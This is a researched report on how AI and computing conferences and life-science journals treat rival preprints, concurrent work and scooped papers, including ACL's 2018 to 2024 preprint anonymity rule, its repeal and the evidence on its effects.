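Reviewers often come across the rival's preprint without prompting. *The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026) cites a finding that more than a third of reviewers look for preprints of the papers they are reviewing, and a search for one team's paper can easily turn up another team's paper on the same idea. ICLR also asks reviewers to look up related work as they read. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences cover language processing, asks them to finish the paper and form a first impression before they search.

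The reviewer then has to judge what the submission adds. If the preprint contains the same main idea, the reviewer may treat that idea as known and give credit only for the rest. A careful second team's remaining contribution is mostly better testing, which reviewers may value less than the idea. CVPR's organisers advise reviewers to welcome bold new ideas "even if they have not been tested on many datasets". This advice is reasonable for an original idea from a small lab, but when two teams have the same idea, it favours the one that posted quickly over the one that did the testing.

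CVPR also requires reviewers who think the work has been done before to name the earlier papers and explain how closely they match. This discourages vague dismissals, but a dated preprint is the kind of reference these reviewers need.

A more sympathetic reviewer may ask the team to run the rival's method on the team's datasets. That could take a few days if the rival has released its code. If not, the team has to rebuild the method from the paper, which is harder when the paper gives few details. At CVPR 2026, authors received their reviews on 22 January and had to reply by 29 January. The computer vision community passed a motion in 2018 under which reviewers may not ask for substantial new experiments in that week or mark a paper down for lacking them. Under a 2024 motion, reviewers should also ask for a comparison only if the other paper or its code came out long enough before the submission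 deadline.

Reviewers who do not check dates can also mistake a later preprint for earlier work. Submissions to CVPR 2026 were due on 13 November 2025, but reviewers did not receive them until 15 December. A rival preprint posted in early December would have been public before any reviewer opened the submission, but the submitting team could not have seen it before the deadline.

### What the rules require

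Most conferences set a concurrent-work window before the submission deadline. Authors do not have to compare their work against papers that came out within that window. The table gives the rules from the conferences' own pages, including NeurIPS (2026) and ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*.

| Conference | Window | Do preprints count as prior work once they are older than the window? | Must authors cite concurrent work? | Must authors compare with it? |
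|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Two months, for peer-reviewed papers | No comparison required with papers that are only on arXiv, whatever their age | Encouraged | No |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Papers that appeared online after 1 March 2026 | Yes, on the same terms as published papers | Yes | Where feasible, but reviewers should not reject on this basis |
| ICML | Two months | Yes | No | No |
| CVPR 2026 | No fixed length; "recent" arXiv papers | Unclear, but a similar idea on arXiv cannot be the only reason to reject | Only if it directly inspired the work | No |
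| ACL | Three months | Yes, with some leniency for recent or little-cited ones | Yes, as far as feasible | No detailed comparison |

ICLR's rule is the most lenient toward a team whose rival has only posted a preprint. Its two-month window applies to papers in peer-reviewed venues, so for the deadline of 24 September 2025 authors could ignore any such paper published on or after 24 July. They did not have to compare their work with arXiv papers at all, and ICLR does not let reviewers reject a submission for lacking such a comparison. But the rule covers only missing comparisons, so a reviewer can still decide that an idea is no longer new because a preprint already contains it.

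ICML tells reviewers to treat work made public less than two months before the submission deadline as independent research rather than prior work. Such work doesn't count against a submission's novelty, and authors don't have to compare against it. The exemption doesn't cover papers that share authors with the submission, so a team can't use it to avoid discussing its own recent work.

CVPR reviewers should not reject a paper solely because a similar idea is already on arXiv, and this protection has no time limit. However, it depends heavily on the word "solely". A reviewer who mentions the preprint and one other weakness complies with the rule, and nobody can tell how much each influenced the decision.

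The rules also leave some doubt about which date counts when a preprint is revised. If a rival team posts a preprint in January and adds most of its experiments in April, a conference that counts from January treats the whole paper as prior work at a May deadline, even though the results the second team has to match are only a few weeks old. NeurIPS lets the area chair, the senior researcher who oversees a paper's reviews, decide difficult cases like this one. The concurrent-work rules of the other four conferences do not cover revised preprints.

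There is little evidence on how closely reviewers follow these rules. Pranav and colleagues surveyed 75 researchers in language processing in autumn 2025, and one complained that "reviewers expect authors to comment on every new paper on arXiv". Pranav and colleagues point out that this would violate ACL's policy. A reviewer may still suggest a relevant preprint, since ACL expects authors to discuss concurrent work where they can. One complaint can't show how often reviewers insist on every preprint.

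### One paper, two deadlines

An invented example shows how a window can close on a careful team. On 10 January, a rival posts a preprint with a new method for estimating distances from a single photograph, tested only indoors. The careful team, which has been developing the same method since the autumn, spends the winter testing it indoors and outdoors against all the usual baselines. It submits its paper on 15 March to a conference with a three-month window.

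The window for concurrent work reaches back to 15 December, so it covers the rival's 64-day-old preprint. The team cites and briefly discusses the preprint. The reviewers accept that the two teams worked independently but reject the paper because its explanation of the method is confusing and one experiment has a mistake.

The team corrects both faults and submits again on 15 May. The window now reaches back only to 15 February, so the rival's preprint, which is 125 days old, counts as prior work. The team has to compare the two methods in detail, and reviewers may ask what is new. The team's paper is better than it was in March, and the rival may not have changed its own since January, but the two-month delay has made the team's paper harder to publish.

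Other conferences would have treated the same dates differently. At the 15 March deadline, ICML's two-month window would have reached back only to 15 January, so the preprint, posted five days earlier, would have counted as prior work from the start. At ICLR, the team would not have had to compare its work with the preprint at either deadline. If the rival had also published a peer-reviewed version in early March, that version would have been concurrent work on 15 March but prior work on 15 May, when the team would have had to compare its work with it.

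The window moves because conferences count back from the deadline of the current submission. Submitting the paper earlier or posting it as a preprint does not fix the window's dates. If the team had put its paper on arXiv on 15 March, anyone could have seen that it finished about two months after its rival, but in May the three-month rule would still have made the rival's paper prior work.

Even good papers often need more than one submission to be accepted. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, a 2025 position paper, collects evidence that chance plays a part in conference decisions. In 2014, NeurIPS rejected the paper that introduced knowledge distillation, now a common way to train a small model to imitate a large one. ICLR first rejected the paper on Adam, which became a standard method for training neural networks, and then reversed its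 decision.

In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of submissions to two separate committees. Both times the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and each rejected roughly half of the papers the other accepted. If a strong paper has an even chance at each attempt, half of strong papers need a second attempt and a quarter need a third. A window of two or three months will therefore probably close before many careful teams get their work accepted.

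### Decisions on the public record

Outsiders can study some conferences' decisions much more easily than others'. ICLR publishes every submission and its reviews, including those of rejected and withdrawn papers, and does not delete them. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers and lets rejected authors choose whether to make theirs public. CVPR treats submissions as confidential and tells reviewers to destroy their copies afterwards. The public record therefore contains much more about how reviewers treat a second paper in machine learning than in computer vision.

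In one well-known case, ICLR 2020 rejected *RoBERTa*, a careful re-evaluation of the language model BERT. Google released BERT in 2018 and trained it to fill in words hidden in a text. Other labs soon published models that beat it. For *RoBERTa*, researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington measured how much BERT's results depended on choices such as the amount of training data. They found that BERT was "significantly undertrained" and that, with better training, the same design could match or exceed every model published since.

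This result was important because it meant that some of the newer methods may have looked better only by comparison with a badly trained baseline. But ICLR rejected the paper. It was openly a replication study, and reviewers looking for a new method would have found very little in it.

A concurrent-work rule could not have prevented RoBERTa's rejection, because BERT had come out nearly a year before the deadline. Reviewers ask what is new in a paper, which puts careful measurement of an existing method, such as RoBERTa's study of BERT, at a disadvantage. RoBERTa was also trained on about ten times as much text as BERT, and a reviewer could fairly object that few labs could repeat the work or learn much from a result that depended on so much computing power. Researchers still used RoBERTa, which was already on arXiv, and it became one of the most popular language models of its time.

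Reviewers at other conferences sometimes excuse a lack of novelty. NeurIPS (2019) accepted a paper despite "some complaints about the novelty of the methods". According to the review summary, the reviewers agreed that the results were very impressive and would be useful to practitioners, and considered this impact enough to justify publication. A similar argument could have applied to RoBERTa at ICLR a few months later. Two decisions at different conferences can't show which is typical, but they do show that reviewers can reward strong results when the method is not very original.

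Another ICLR 2020 rejection shows the risk of reading too much into a single decision. RigL is a method for training neural networks with most of their connections switched off, and its developers tested it largely on image recognition. ICLR rejected the paper, and ICML accepted it a few months later. In his 2020 blog post *Game of Numbers*, first author Utku Evci wrote that he had held back his account of the rejection because the team feared it might affect the ICML reviews. NeurIPS rejected a paper on the safety training of language models in 2024, and ICLR gave it a best-paper award in 2025. According to its senior author, the key contributions had not changed significantly in between.

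ICLR's guide for reviewers includes a real review from an earlier conference that handles novelty better than a flat statement that the idea is already known, which gives a second team nothing to answer. The reviewer suspected that an earlier paper had already proved one of the submission's theorems, named that paper and asked, "Is your Theorem 2 somehow an extension?" A second team could answer a question like that in a paragraph. The reviewer still leaned towards acceptance and offered to raise the score if the authors cleared up this and some other points.

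Reviewers are much more receptive to a careful second paper if it proves the first one wrong. Tom Dietterich, the arXiv moderator, gave AIhub an example from computer vision. Several papers at ICLR 2018 claimed to protect image-recognition systems against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to a picture that make a system misread it. Before the conference took place, a group from Berkeley and MIT examined nine defences and broke six completely and a seventh in part, though Dietterich said they had defeated them all. The group's paper won a best-paper award at ICML that year. If equally thorough tests had shown that the defences worked, reviewers would probably have asked what was new.

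### Losing to a weak preprint

In Dietterich's example, public posting worked well because everybody quickly learned that the defences did not work. In the same conversation, Sabine Hauert, the roboticist who lost a race to a preprint that peer reviewers had almost rejected, described the opposite experience. She said that publishing a robotics paper can take a year, and that in the meantime somebody else can post on arXiv and "almost kill your idea".

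The concurrent-work rules would do little for her, because they tell reviewers how to treat the second paper, and in her account a press release had already won the preprint public attention. The rules also ignore quality, so a rival's preprint becomes prior work after two or three months even if it is barely acceptable, and a careful team has to address it as it would a strong paper. Like Strickland, conferences go by the date because quality is harder to agree on.

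Hauert did not name the preprint or describe a reviewer rejecting her work because of it, so her account is better evidence of how a team can lose credit than of how it can lose a place at a conference. She thought the trouble came from having two systems in parallel, with some teams posting immediately and others waiting for reviews. She did not blame arXiv itself, whose speed and openness she likes. She suggested that either everyone should use arXiv or the publication system should become as fast and open.

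AI researchers have moved closer than roboticists to routinely posting preprints, but even in language processing, about half of the papers at ACL's 2025 conferences had no preprint out during review.

### Copying, and the case for a novelty test

Reviewers need some way to check whether a paper is new. The NAACL 2016 speaker who annoyed Ehud Reiter did not know the earlier work on his own problem, and a reviewer who did could have pointed him to it. Without such a check, a team could take a method from last year's conference, tune it a little and submit it as original work. Conferences would then give some of their limited places to papers from which readers learned nothing new.

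A long concurrent-work window would also help people who copy. When the idea is simple, three months is plenty of time to read a preprint, rebuild the method, run it on a few more datasets and submit the result as independent work. Double-blind review makes copying harder to catch, because reviewers cannot ask colleagues what the authors were working on before the preprint appeared. Even if the copier did more thorough experiments, the original team would deserve the credit for the idea.

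Conferences guard against copying in different ways. NeurIPS treats any paper that influenced a submission as prior work, whatever its date, and gives extra scrutiny to submissions that closely resemble concurrent work. ICML relies more on keeping the concurrent-work window short. Its authors do not have to discuss concurrent work, so an independent team can submit without searching for last month's preprints. However, a copier can leave out the paper he copied, and reviewers may never hear of it. ACL has a longer window but expects authors to cite and discuss concurrent work where they can.

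ACL's combination of expecting a citation but not a comparison seems the better one. Citing a preprint takes an honest team a sentence or two, while comparing with it may take weeks. A copier who has to cite the rival's paper gives reviewers a reason to look at it, and one who leaves it out will find the omission harder to explain if reviewers find the paper anyway. Because an honest team can miss a recent preprint, ACL asks reviewers to point out the missing paper without penalising the authors, especially if the preprint is new or has few citations.

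It is unclear how much copying occurs. The research that Zhou and colleagues cited found little, though successful copying would be hard to detect. The extra scrutiny at NeurIPS may also fall on honest teams, because two groups that reach the same result independently will submit similar papers.

A conference could protect the second team for longer without widening the window by counting from the date when the team first made its paper public, instead of from the latest deadline. In the example, the two papers would then stay 64 days apart however often reviewers rejected the second one. A copier would have no more time to copy than under the present three-month rule, but one who wasn't caught would stay protected for longer. ICLR already creates the necessary record by publishing its rejected submissions. Elsewhere, teams would have to post a preprint to establish the date, which would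 give them another reason to post early.

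## Computational linguistics limits preprints, 2018 to 2024

From 2018 until early 2024, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) limited when authors could post preprints. This went further than rules on concurrent work, which tell reviewers how to treat existing preprints. ACL conferences rejected papers that authors had posted online under their own names shortly before the deadline or during review. The main purpose was to stop reviewers from learning who had written a paper, but one clause explicitly addressed flag-planting.

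### What members wanted in 2017

ACL surveyed its members in June 2017, the same month Yoav Goldberg attacked the MILA preprint on text generation. *Report on ACL Survey on Preprint Publishing and Reviewing* (Foster, Hearst and colleagues, 2017) analysed 623 complete responses, from about a fifth of the membership.

Just over half of the respondents (53%) still seldom or never posted preprints of their papers, while 22% always or often did. Graduate students were the most likely to post, with 56% doing so at least sometimes, compared with 36% of researchers in academic jobs. Of the 134 respondents who sometimes posted before a conference had accepted or rejected their paper, 107 said they wanted to publicise their work as soon as it was ready. Many also wanted to date-stamp their ideas.

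Double-blind review was important to 88% of the same respondents, and 65% thought it mattered more than being able to post preprints, while 9% thought the reverse. Asked how ACL should review papers in future, 240 people (39%) chose a ban on preprints before acceptance as one of their preferred options, and 147 of them chose nothing else. A ban also seemed unlikely to put off many submitters, since 87% said they would probably still submit their work to ACL if it imposed one.

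In the written comments, one respondent thought that encouraging early posting "penalizes researchers who value quality more than short-term hypes". Another did not want reviewers to treat preprints as prior work, because people would then "publish any scrap of result on preprint servers to serve as prior art". That worry was realistic, since 14% of respondents who had reviewed for ACL said they marked a paper down for not citing a very relevant preprint, and 20% for not comparing its results with one.

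The most popular practical suggestion was to persuade preprint servers to accept anonymous papers, which 55% of respondents supported. This would have let a team establish a date without revealing its name to reviewers. A few respondents saw drawbacks, such as citations to a paper with no known author.

### The rule and its ban on updates

A working group drew up the new policy after the survey and an open discussion at ACL's conference in Vancouver that August. The policy took effect with NAACL 2018, one of the society's main conferences. It set an "anonymity period" that began one month before the submission deadline and ended when the authors received a decision or withdrew the paper. ACL would reject a submission if its authors posted a preprint under their own names during this period.

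Authors could still post a preprint before the period began, although ACL encouraged them to wait. They had to declare it when they submitted the paper, and ACL asked them not to publicise it until the period ended. ACL allowed anonymous preprints at any time, but few platforms supported them.

Authors also could not update a named preprint during the period. ACL said this was to stop them from getting round the rule by "flag planting" with a placeholder more than a month in advance. Suppose a conference had a deadline of 15 March and announced decisions on 15 June. Without the ban, a team could have posted a four-page sketch on 10 February, finished its experiments in March and replaced the sketch with the full paper the day after the deadline. Under the ban, the team could not change the sketch until June.

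This made a placeholder less useful, but posting one still helped. The team could upload the full paper in June, and arXiv would still date the first version to February. A team that waited until its experiments were complete could not post under its own name until June.

The rule came with the three-month window for concurrent work. ACL said the whole policy aimed to protect double-blind review "without sacrificing the positive effects of preprint publishing". Because the policy was not meant to slow research down, its success or failure is weak evidence of whether a rule designed to do so would work.

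### Racing to finish a month early

The rule gave authors who wanted a public date a new deadline, one month before the real one. In *Comment 267*, an anonymous respondent to ACL's 2022 survey on reviewing wrote that people were "racing to finish their papers a month before the submission deadline" so that they could post to arXiv and still submit to ACL. The respondent thought that the rule did not keep authors anonymous and that its only effect for many of them was the earlier deadline.

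Another survey respondent, in *Comment 158*, thought the rule encouraged authors to post a rough version before the period began. Authors submitting to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, which had no such period, could revise much more before posting. If that is right, the ban on updates made this worse, because a team that rushed out a draft to beat the cut-off could not correct it for months, and people read the rough version in the meantime.

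These are two people's impressions and don't show how many authors behaved this way. Large, well-funded groups probably found this easier. A graduate student at a leading university told Pranav and colleagues, who studied the policy after its repeal, that researchers at better-resourced institutions had a better chance of working around it by finishing a month early. A student with less computing time and fewer co-authors is more likely to be running experiments until the last week.

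By then ACL's reviewing system had lengthened the anonymity period for many authors. ACL Rolling Review, a service shared by ACL's conferences, reviews papers in cycles throughout the year. Authors submit to a cycle, receive reviews, and then "commit" the reviewed paper to a conference, which decides whether to accept it. Submission and commitment each had their own anonymity period. ACL Rolling Review's *Response to ACL 2023 Questions* (2023) gives two examples. Authors who submitted in October and committed to the EACL conference in December could not post preprints for four months, from 15 September to 15 January. Authors who submitted in October but committed to NAACL in February could not post from 15 September to 15 December, could post for the next month, and then could not post again from 15 January until the decision.

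A rejection could extend the wait. If EACL rejected a paper in mid-January and the team resubmitted it on 15 February, the next anonymity period would already have begun. Since reviewing took up to two months, the team could not have posted under its own name until about mid-April, seven months after the first period started. If a rival from a machine learning lab had posted the same idea on 20 October, five days after the team first submitted, that preprint would have been 118 days old by 15 February, so reviewers could have treated it as prior work. The team would have had no public record under its own name showing that it had finished first.

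ACL Rolling Review let authors publish an anonymous preprint when they submitted, which would have given their work a public date. But an anonymous preprint offered little to researchers who post to be noticed, and visibility was the reason for posting that computing researchers gave most often in interviews with Zhou and colleagues.

### Goldberg on when a famous author's preprint harms others

In 2023, ACL put Goldberg on a committee to reconsider the rule. His 2017 post had attacked flag-planting, but he now tried to work out how much early posting harms other authors during review. He published the analysis on GitHub as his personal opinion.

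Goldberg separated two kinds of bias. Reviewers may be prejudiced against some authors, but those authors can protect themselves by not posting preprints. If hardly anybody else stayed anonymous, reviewers might become suspicious of those who did, but Goldberg noted that this had not happened at machine learning conferences that allow posting at any time. Reviewers may also favour famous authors, and preprints make this bias worse. Goldberg doubted that it was large in language processing, since people with a big enough reputation to benefit are also good at writing papers that reviewers accept, but for the sake of argument he assumed that it was real and strong.

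Goldberg then set aside the unfairness of a famous author getting a better score for the same work, and asked whether anyone else loses a place because of it. Conferences accept roughly a fifth of submissions, and in his rough account the organisers sort papers into "yes", "no" and "maybe". The "yes" papers get in, and the "maybe" papers compete for the remaining places. A famous author's higher score makes no difference to a paper that would have been rejected anyway, and if both papers are clear acceptances, both get in. Another paper can lose its place only when both it and the famous author's paper are borderline, except in the rare case where the boost pushes the weakest "yes" paper into the "maybe" group.

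Conferences also sort papers into subject tracks and fill each track mostly from its own submissions. A dialogue systems researcher therefore does not lose out when reviewers overrate a famous author's paper on large language models.

Suppose a hypothetical track has 100 papers and 20 places. Reviewers put 12 papers in "yes" and 16 in "maybe", so the 16 borderline papers compete for 8 places and each has a 50% chance. If one famous author's reputation moves a paper from "maybe" to "yes", the remaining 15 compete for 7 places and each has a 47% chance, which is a small loss, as Goldberg argued. But if reputation promotes four borderline papers, the other 12 compete for 4 places and the chance falls to 33%. Goldberg considered one famous author at a time, so the argument is weakest for popular subjects, where there may be several.

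He accepted that popular subjects were the difficult case. Authors have the strongest reason to post during review when a topic is moving fast, and there a famous author's advantage may really cost other people places. But in those topics the less famous authors also need to post quickly. If they wait, somebody else may post the same idea before their reviews arrive, and that person may be submitting to a machine learning conference with no restrictions. Goldberg concluded that waiting for a fully anonymous review in a hot topic was "a failing strategy, regardless of what NLP conferences do". (NLP, or natural language processing, is the field's other name.)

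The strongest argument against the rule is that ACL could bind only authors who submitted to its own conferences. Researchers who obeyed the rule still had to compete with people it did not cover, so it weakened their position without slowing the race. This argument is the strongest because it does not depend on how much reviewers favour famous people.

Finally, Goldberg argued that a famous author's paper could help a little-known researcher whose papers on the same unfashionable subject kept being rejected. The famous author might post the paper, publicise it, and get it accepted partly on reputation. Goldberg thought this was unfair but would still help the first researcher, because reviewers would now regard the subject as legitimate.

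Liang Huang, another researcher, disagreed completely in a comment below the post. In that situation, he wrote, the well-known group had partly or completely scooped the little-known author, whose work would now be even harder to publish. Goldberg agreed on 8 September 2023 that being scooped was no advantage, but he still thought a famous author's paper would help if it was on the same topic but did something different.

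Huang and Goldberg were describing different cases, and which one applies depends on how much the papers overlap. When the papers overlap almost entirely, Hill and Stein's study of protein races supports Huang, since little-known teams lost more citations to a famous rival than to an equally little-known one. There is no similar measurement for Goldberg's case, in which the famous paper opens up a subject for others.

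### Does posting early help a paper get accepted?

Goldberg was guessing about how much reviewers favour authors they recognise. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had tried to measure the benefit of early posting at ICLR, which never had an anonymity period and publishes its rejections. *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance* covers 10,297 papers submitted to the 2018 to 2022 conferences, of which 1,486 had appeared on arXiv before the reviewing deadline.

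Authors may choose to post their best work early, so a simple comparison of acceptance rates would mislead. Elazar and colleagues therefore paired each early preprint with a similar submission that its authors had not posted early, matching on 18 characteristics, including topic, length, the authors' citation counts and the rank of their institutions.

Matching cannot remove differences in quality that nobody recorded, so the study used later citations to check for them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of the early preprints and 32% of the matched papers were accepted, a gap of 8 percentage points. Suppose also that 55% of the early preprints and 49% of the matched papers later became highly cited, a gap of 6 points. If posting early does not itself affect citations, the 6 points must come from a difference in quality. The method assumes that this difference also adds 6 points to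 the acceptance rate, and attributes the remaining 2 points to early posting.

They repeated the calculation with nine definitions of "highly cited". In seven of the nine, the estimated effect on acceptance was below 4 percentage points, and in four it was not statistically significant. They also found no significant difference between more and less cited authors, or between higher- and lower-ranked institutions.

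If posting early attracts extra citations, as people who plant flags hope, the method subtracts too much and understates the benefit in review. Elazar and colleagues reduced this problem by counting each paper's citations from the day it first appeared anywhere, so that early preprints did not gain from having been online longer. ACL had written its ban on updates to prevent flag-planting, but six years after Goldberg's complaint about the MILA paper, Elazar and colleagues knew of no study that had demonstrated the behaviour. They thought it was a plausible concern and invited somebody to carry out such a study.

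### Why ACL gave up the rule

ACL's executive committee discussed the policy in Toronto on 9 July 2023. According to ACL's *2023Q3 Minutes* (2023), it decided to set up a working group with people who held different positions, and to consult members widely. The group's contacts included Goldberg and Joakim Nivre, who had worked on the 2017 survey. In September, the group used ACL's *Survey on Anonymity Period Policy* (2023) to ask members whether authors should be allowed to post their papers at any time, and whether they should be allowed to mention the preprints at any time, including on social media. Together, these changes would amount to cancelling the anonymity period.

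According to Pranav and colleagues, critics argued that the rule hurt early-career researchers, who could not promote their work while looking for jobs and might see similar work appear online while their own had to stay hidden. Established researchers had less need to publish quickly. Members had also asked the organisers of ACL Rolling Review why ACL had a ban when NeurIPS did not, and what it achieved when anyone could still find a paper posted more than a month before the deadline.

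In ACL's *2024Q1 Reports* (2024), the society's ethics committee objected that nobody had consulted it about the survey. It had written to warn the working group that respondents might not be typical, especially since ACL had advertised the survey partly on social media. It recommended discussion groups with researchers from poorly represented regions. It also argued that reviewers judge work more favourably when they see a well-known name, and that any preprint platform the field used should require anonymous submission. The committee was itself divided, and some members were unhappy with the outcome.

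ACL adopted the working group's recommendations on 12 January 2024, and the anonymity period ended for papers submitted to the 15 February deadline. Authors still have to remove their names from the submission, but they may post and discuss the paper elsewhere at any time.

Three measures now partly replace the old rule. ACL Rolling Review gives priority to reviewers who do not know who wrote a paper, and reviewers must disclose what they already know about it. ACL also warns authors that it will be harder to find reviewers for a heavily publicised paper. It offers additional awards to papers that stayed anonymous throughout, to make up for what it calls their "publicity deficit". Conferences give outstanding-paper awards to between 1.5% and 2.5% of all accepted papers, and then to the same share of the papers that stayed anonymous. A conference with 2,000 accepted papers, half of them anonymous,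 would give 30 to 50 ordinary awards and another 15 to 25 to the anonymous papers.

The prizes may persuade a few authors to wait, but they are unlikely to compensate a team that is scooped. Fewer than 3% of the anonymous papers would win one of the additional awards, and a prize committee is less likely to find a paper surprising if a rival's preprint came first.

### What happened after the repeal

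*The Double Bind*, by Pranav and colleagues, is the main study of the rule's effects and what followed. They checked whether 46,923 papers published at ACL's conferences and related ones between 2019 and 2025 had arXiv preprints. They also surveyed 75 researchers, interviewed 14 people and analysed 1,923 reviews.

The share of papers with a preprint online before the submission deadline rose from 19.9% in 2023 to 39.3% in 2024 and 47.8% in 2025. Preprinting was already becoming more common before the repeal, so the repeal does not account for all of the increase, but a doubling in one year is hard to explain without it. The figures probably understate the change because they leave out preprints posted between submission and decision, which the old rule had forbidden and the new one allows.

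Pranav and colleagues ranked institutions by number of papers published. In 2019, the top 50 and those ranked below 250th posted early at almost the same rate, 7.5% and 7.9%. By 2025 the rates were 52% for the top 50 and 36% for those below 250th.

The table gives average review scores on a scale from 1 to 5. Only the two differences for the top 50 institutions are statistically significant.

| Institution's rank | Preprint online | No preprint | Reviewer knew the authors | Reviewer did not |
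|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 3.25 | 3.05 | 3.47 | 3.21 |
| 51 to 250 | 3.32 | 3.08 | 3.26 | 3.21 |
| Below 250 | 3.29 | 3.20 | 3.22 | 3.12 |

Reviewers who knew the authors scored papers from the top institutions 0.26 points higher than reviewers who did not, and the gap was much smaller for papers from other institutions. This supports the ethics committee's warning about well-known names. The evidence that preprints themselves favour the top institutions is weaker. Pranav and colleagues report that those institutions gain more from preprints, but papers from the middle group scored 0.24 points higher with a preprint, compared with 0.20 for the top group.

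It is also hard to say what caused the differences in scores. The reviews all concern accepted papers, and only people who agreed to share their reviews are included. Pranav and colleagues argue that looking only at accepted papers controls for quality, but accepted papers still vary a good deal, and reviewers may be more likely to know who wrote a paper if it is unusually good and people are talking about it. Nearly all the reviews date from around the repeal or after it, so they cannot show whether the old rule had kept scores fairer. An analysis of ICLR data that included rejected papers and adjusted for quality found no extra benefit for famous authors, though it measured acceptance rather than scores.

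The survey is more clearly relevant to racing but much less representative. Pranav and colleagues recruited people through open mailing lists, social media and groups for underrepresented researchers, and 59% of respondents took part in such a group. People with strong feelings about preprints were more likely to reply, and the survey received only 75 responses, compared with 623 in 2017.

Of those 75, 40% felt that other researchers' preprints got more attention than their own published work. The figure was 29% at the top 50 institutions and 50% at the others. It was 54% among people working on translation, multilingual systems and languages with little data, and 30% among those in areas such as AI safety and semantics. These groups contain only a few dozen people each, but the pattern fits the evidence from earlier races, in which being noticed depended partly on who had published the work.

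Nearly 60% of respondents thought that everything in the field was moving too fast, while about half liked being able to share their work sooner. At the top institutions, 67% complained about the pace and 58% welcomed early sharing, so at least a quarter of respondents there must have held both views. One professor wanted slower science and "not optimizing for flag planting". Yet only 20% of all respondents thought that preprinting affected whether reviewers accepted their own papers, and several interviewees thought the old rule had done more harm than good. One of them, a junior professor in a country that publishes little in the field, said that the rule had slowed down young researchers by making them less visible.

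## Scoop protection: journals that accept the second paper

ACL tried to limit when authors could claim an idea in public, while some life science publishers have tried to reduce what scientists lose by coming second. Their editors promise not to reject a paper for lack of novelty just because a rival published the same result shortly before. Publishers call this scoop protection. If scientists rush because they expect to lose so much by being scooped, as the protein evidence suggests, reducing that loss should let them take more time. Nobody appears to have measured whether the promises have had this effect, and the evidence that they should comes from a laboratory game and a computer simulation.

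### What the journals promise

EMBO Press publishes five life-science journals, including EMBO Reports. Under an older policy, EMBO Reports editors did not reject a paper because similar findings came out while it was under review or revision. If a rival had scooped the paper before it was submitted, they considered it only in exceptional circumstances. In 2016, according to The Publication Plan's *Preprints support from EMBO and Big Biology* (2016), EMBO Press began protecting authors against scooping starting on the day they posted a preprint, if they submitted the paper to the journal within four months.

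*eLife*, another life-science journal, sets no fixed period. Marder, then its deputy editor, wrote in the 2017 editorial *Scientific Publishing* that the journal's editors had always tried not to penalise a manuscript because a paper on a similar topic had come out "a few weeks or months earlier". Both groups would have been working at about the same time, and two papers make an important finding more credible. She also knew of researchers who had published before doing all the necessary controls because they feared being scooped. She did not extend this leniency to work that repeats results published years or decades ago, and she complained that some authors leave out older papers to make their own look new.

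In *The importance of being second* (January 2018), the staff editors of *PLOS Biology* gave teams six months to submit a paper after a rival publishes the same or similar results or posts them as a preprint. Editors may consider later papers too. The staff editors argued that an independent team's matching result is a kind of "organic" replication, and better evidence than an often costly replication study done afterwards. The scooped paper must still meet the journal's usual standards for depth and potential impact.

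PLOS extended the policy to all its journals in 2020, according to its *Making strides in research reporting* (2021). *PLOS ONE* had never required novelty, but PLOS's other journals had until recently protected authors only from the day they submitted. *PLOS Biology* still makes an exception for its Discovery Reports, for which editors and reviewers consider all published work.

| Publisher | Length of protection | When the clock starts | What counts as the same result |
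|---|---|---|---|
| EMBO Press | Four months to submit after posting a preprint | The team's own preprint or submission | Similar findings |
| *eLife* | No fixed length | The rival's publication | A paper on a similar topic |
| PLOS | Six months, or longer if the editors agree | The rival's paper or preprint | The same or similar results on the same system |

None of these definitions is as exact as Hill and Stein's rule for protein races, so editors have to decide case by case whether two papers report the same result.

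### Why the starting date matters

If a rival publishes on 1 March and a team that has posted nothing submits the same result on 1 June, PLOS would protect the team because only three months have passed. EMBO Press would not, because the rival published before the team had posted or submitted anything.

If the team had posted a preprint on 1 February and submitted on 1 May, both publishers would protect it. But if another journal had rejected the paper first and the team had not submitted it to either publisher until 1 October, both protection periods would have ended. PLOS's *Complementary Research* allows editors to extend the six months if the authors had posted the same version as a preprint within that time. If a rival posts a preprint in January and publishes it in July, PLOS's wording leaves some doubt about which date starts the six months.

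The EMBO rule mainly helps a team that posts a preprint first but takes longer to publish in a journal. It gives little protection to a careful team that finishes second, unless that team had already submitted its paper when the rival's came out. The PLOS rule protects both kinds of team.

Journals already make some allowance for papers under review. In the protein races Hill and Stein studied, nearly all the scooped papers that reached the leading journals were under review when they were scooped. A promise that starts at submission therefore covers teams that already had some chance of publishing there, while PLOS's six months cover teams that had hardly any. EMBO's preprint rule could also cover these teams, but few of the structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed regularly post preprints.

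EMBO has since tied scoop protection to preprints. It helps run Review Commons, a service that reviews a paper before its authors choose a journal. Review Commons (2021) announced that from August of that year authors would have to post a preprint before transferring the paper to one of its affiliated journals. In return, 17 journals, including *eLife* and several PLOS titles, agreed to protect these papers for four months from the first posting. *New policies on preprints and extended scooping protection* (EMBO, 2021) says that authors may post at once or wait until they have read the reviews and made corrections, but the protection starts only when they post.

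In January 2023, *eLife* stopped accepting or rejecting papers after review and began publishing every paper it sent to reviewers, along with their comments, according to The Scientist's *In Publishing, Don't Make the Perfect the Enemy of the Good*. A rival's result can therefore keep a paper out only at the start, when the editors decide whether to have it reviewed.

### One scooped paper, and no count of the others

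*Sometimes you're the scooper, and sometimes you get scooped* (Kim and Corn, 2018) is the fullest account of scoop protection in use, written by the heads of the two labs involved. Jacob Corn's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, had found that some versions of the guide RNA used in CRISPR gene editing set off an immune response in cells. The team finished writing its paper on 21 February 2018, and an editor at *PLOS Biology* was interested. Two days later, Corn learned that Jin-Soo Kim's laboratory in South Korea had just published the same main conclusion in *Genome Research*.

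Corn assumed that his team's paper would go unpublished. After the editor told him about the new policy, he submitted it on 26 February, and the journal published it in July. The two groups had used different cells and tested different guide RNAs, so their papers together showed that the effect was not limited to one set-up. Corn's team cited Kim's paper, acknowledged that it came first and did no further experiments in response to it. Kim was pleased that another laboratory had confirmed his result, and he expected the second paper to bring the first more attention.

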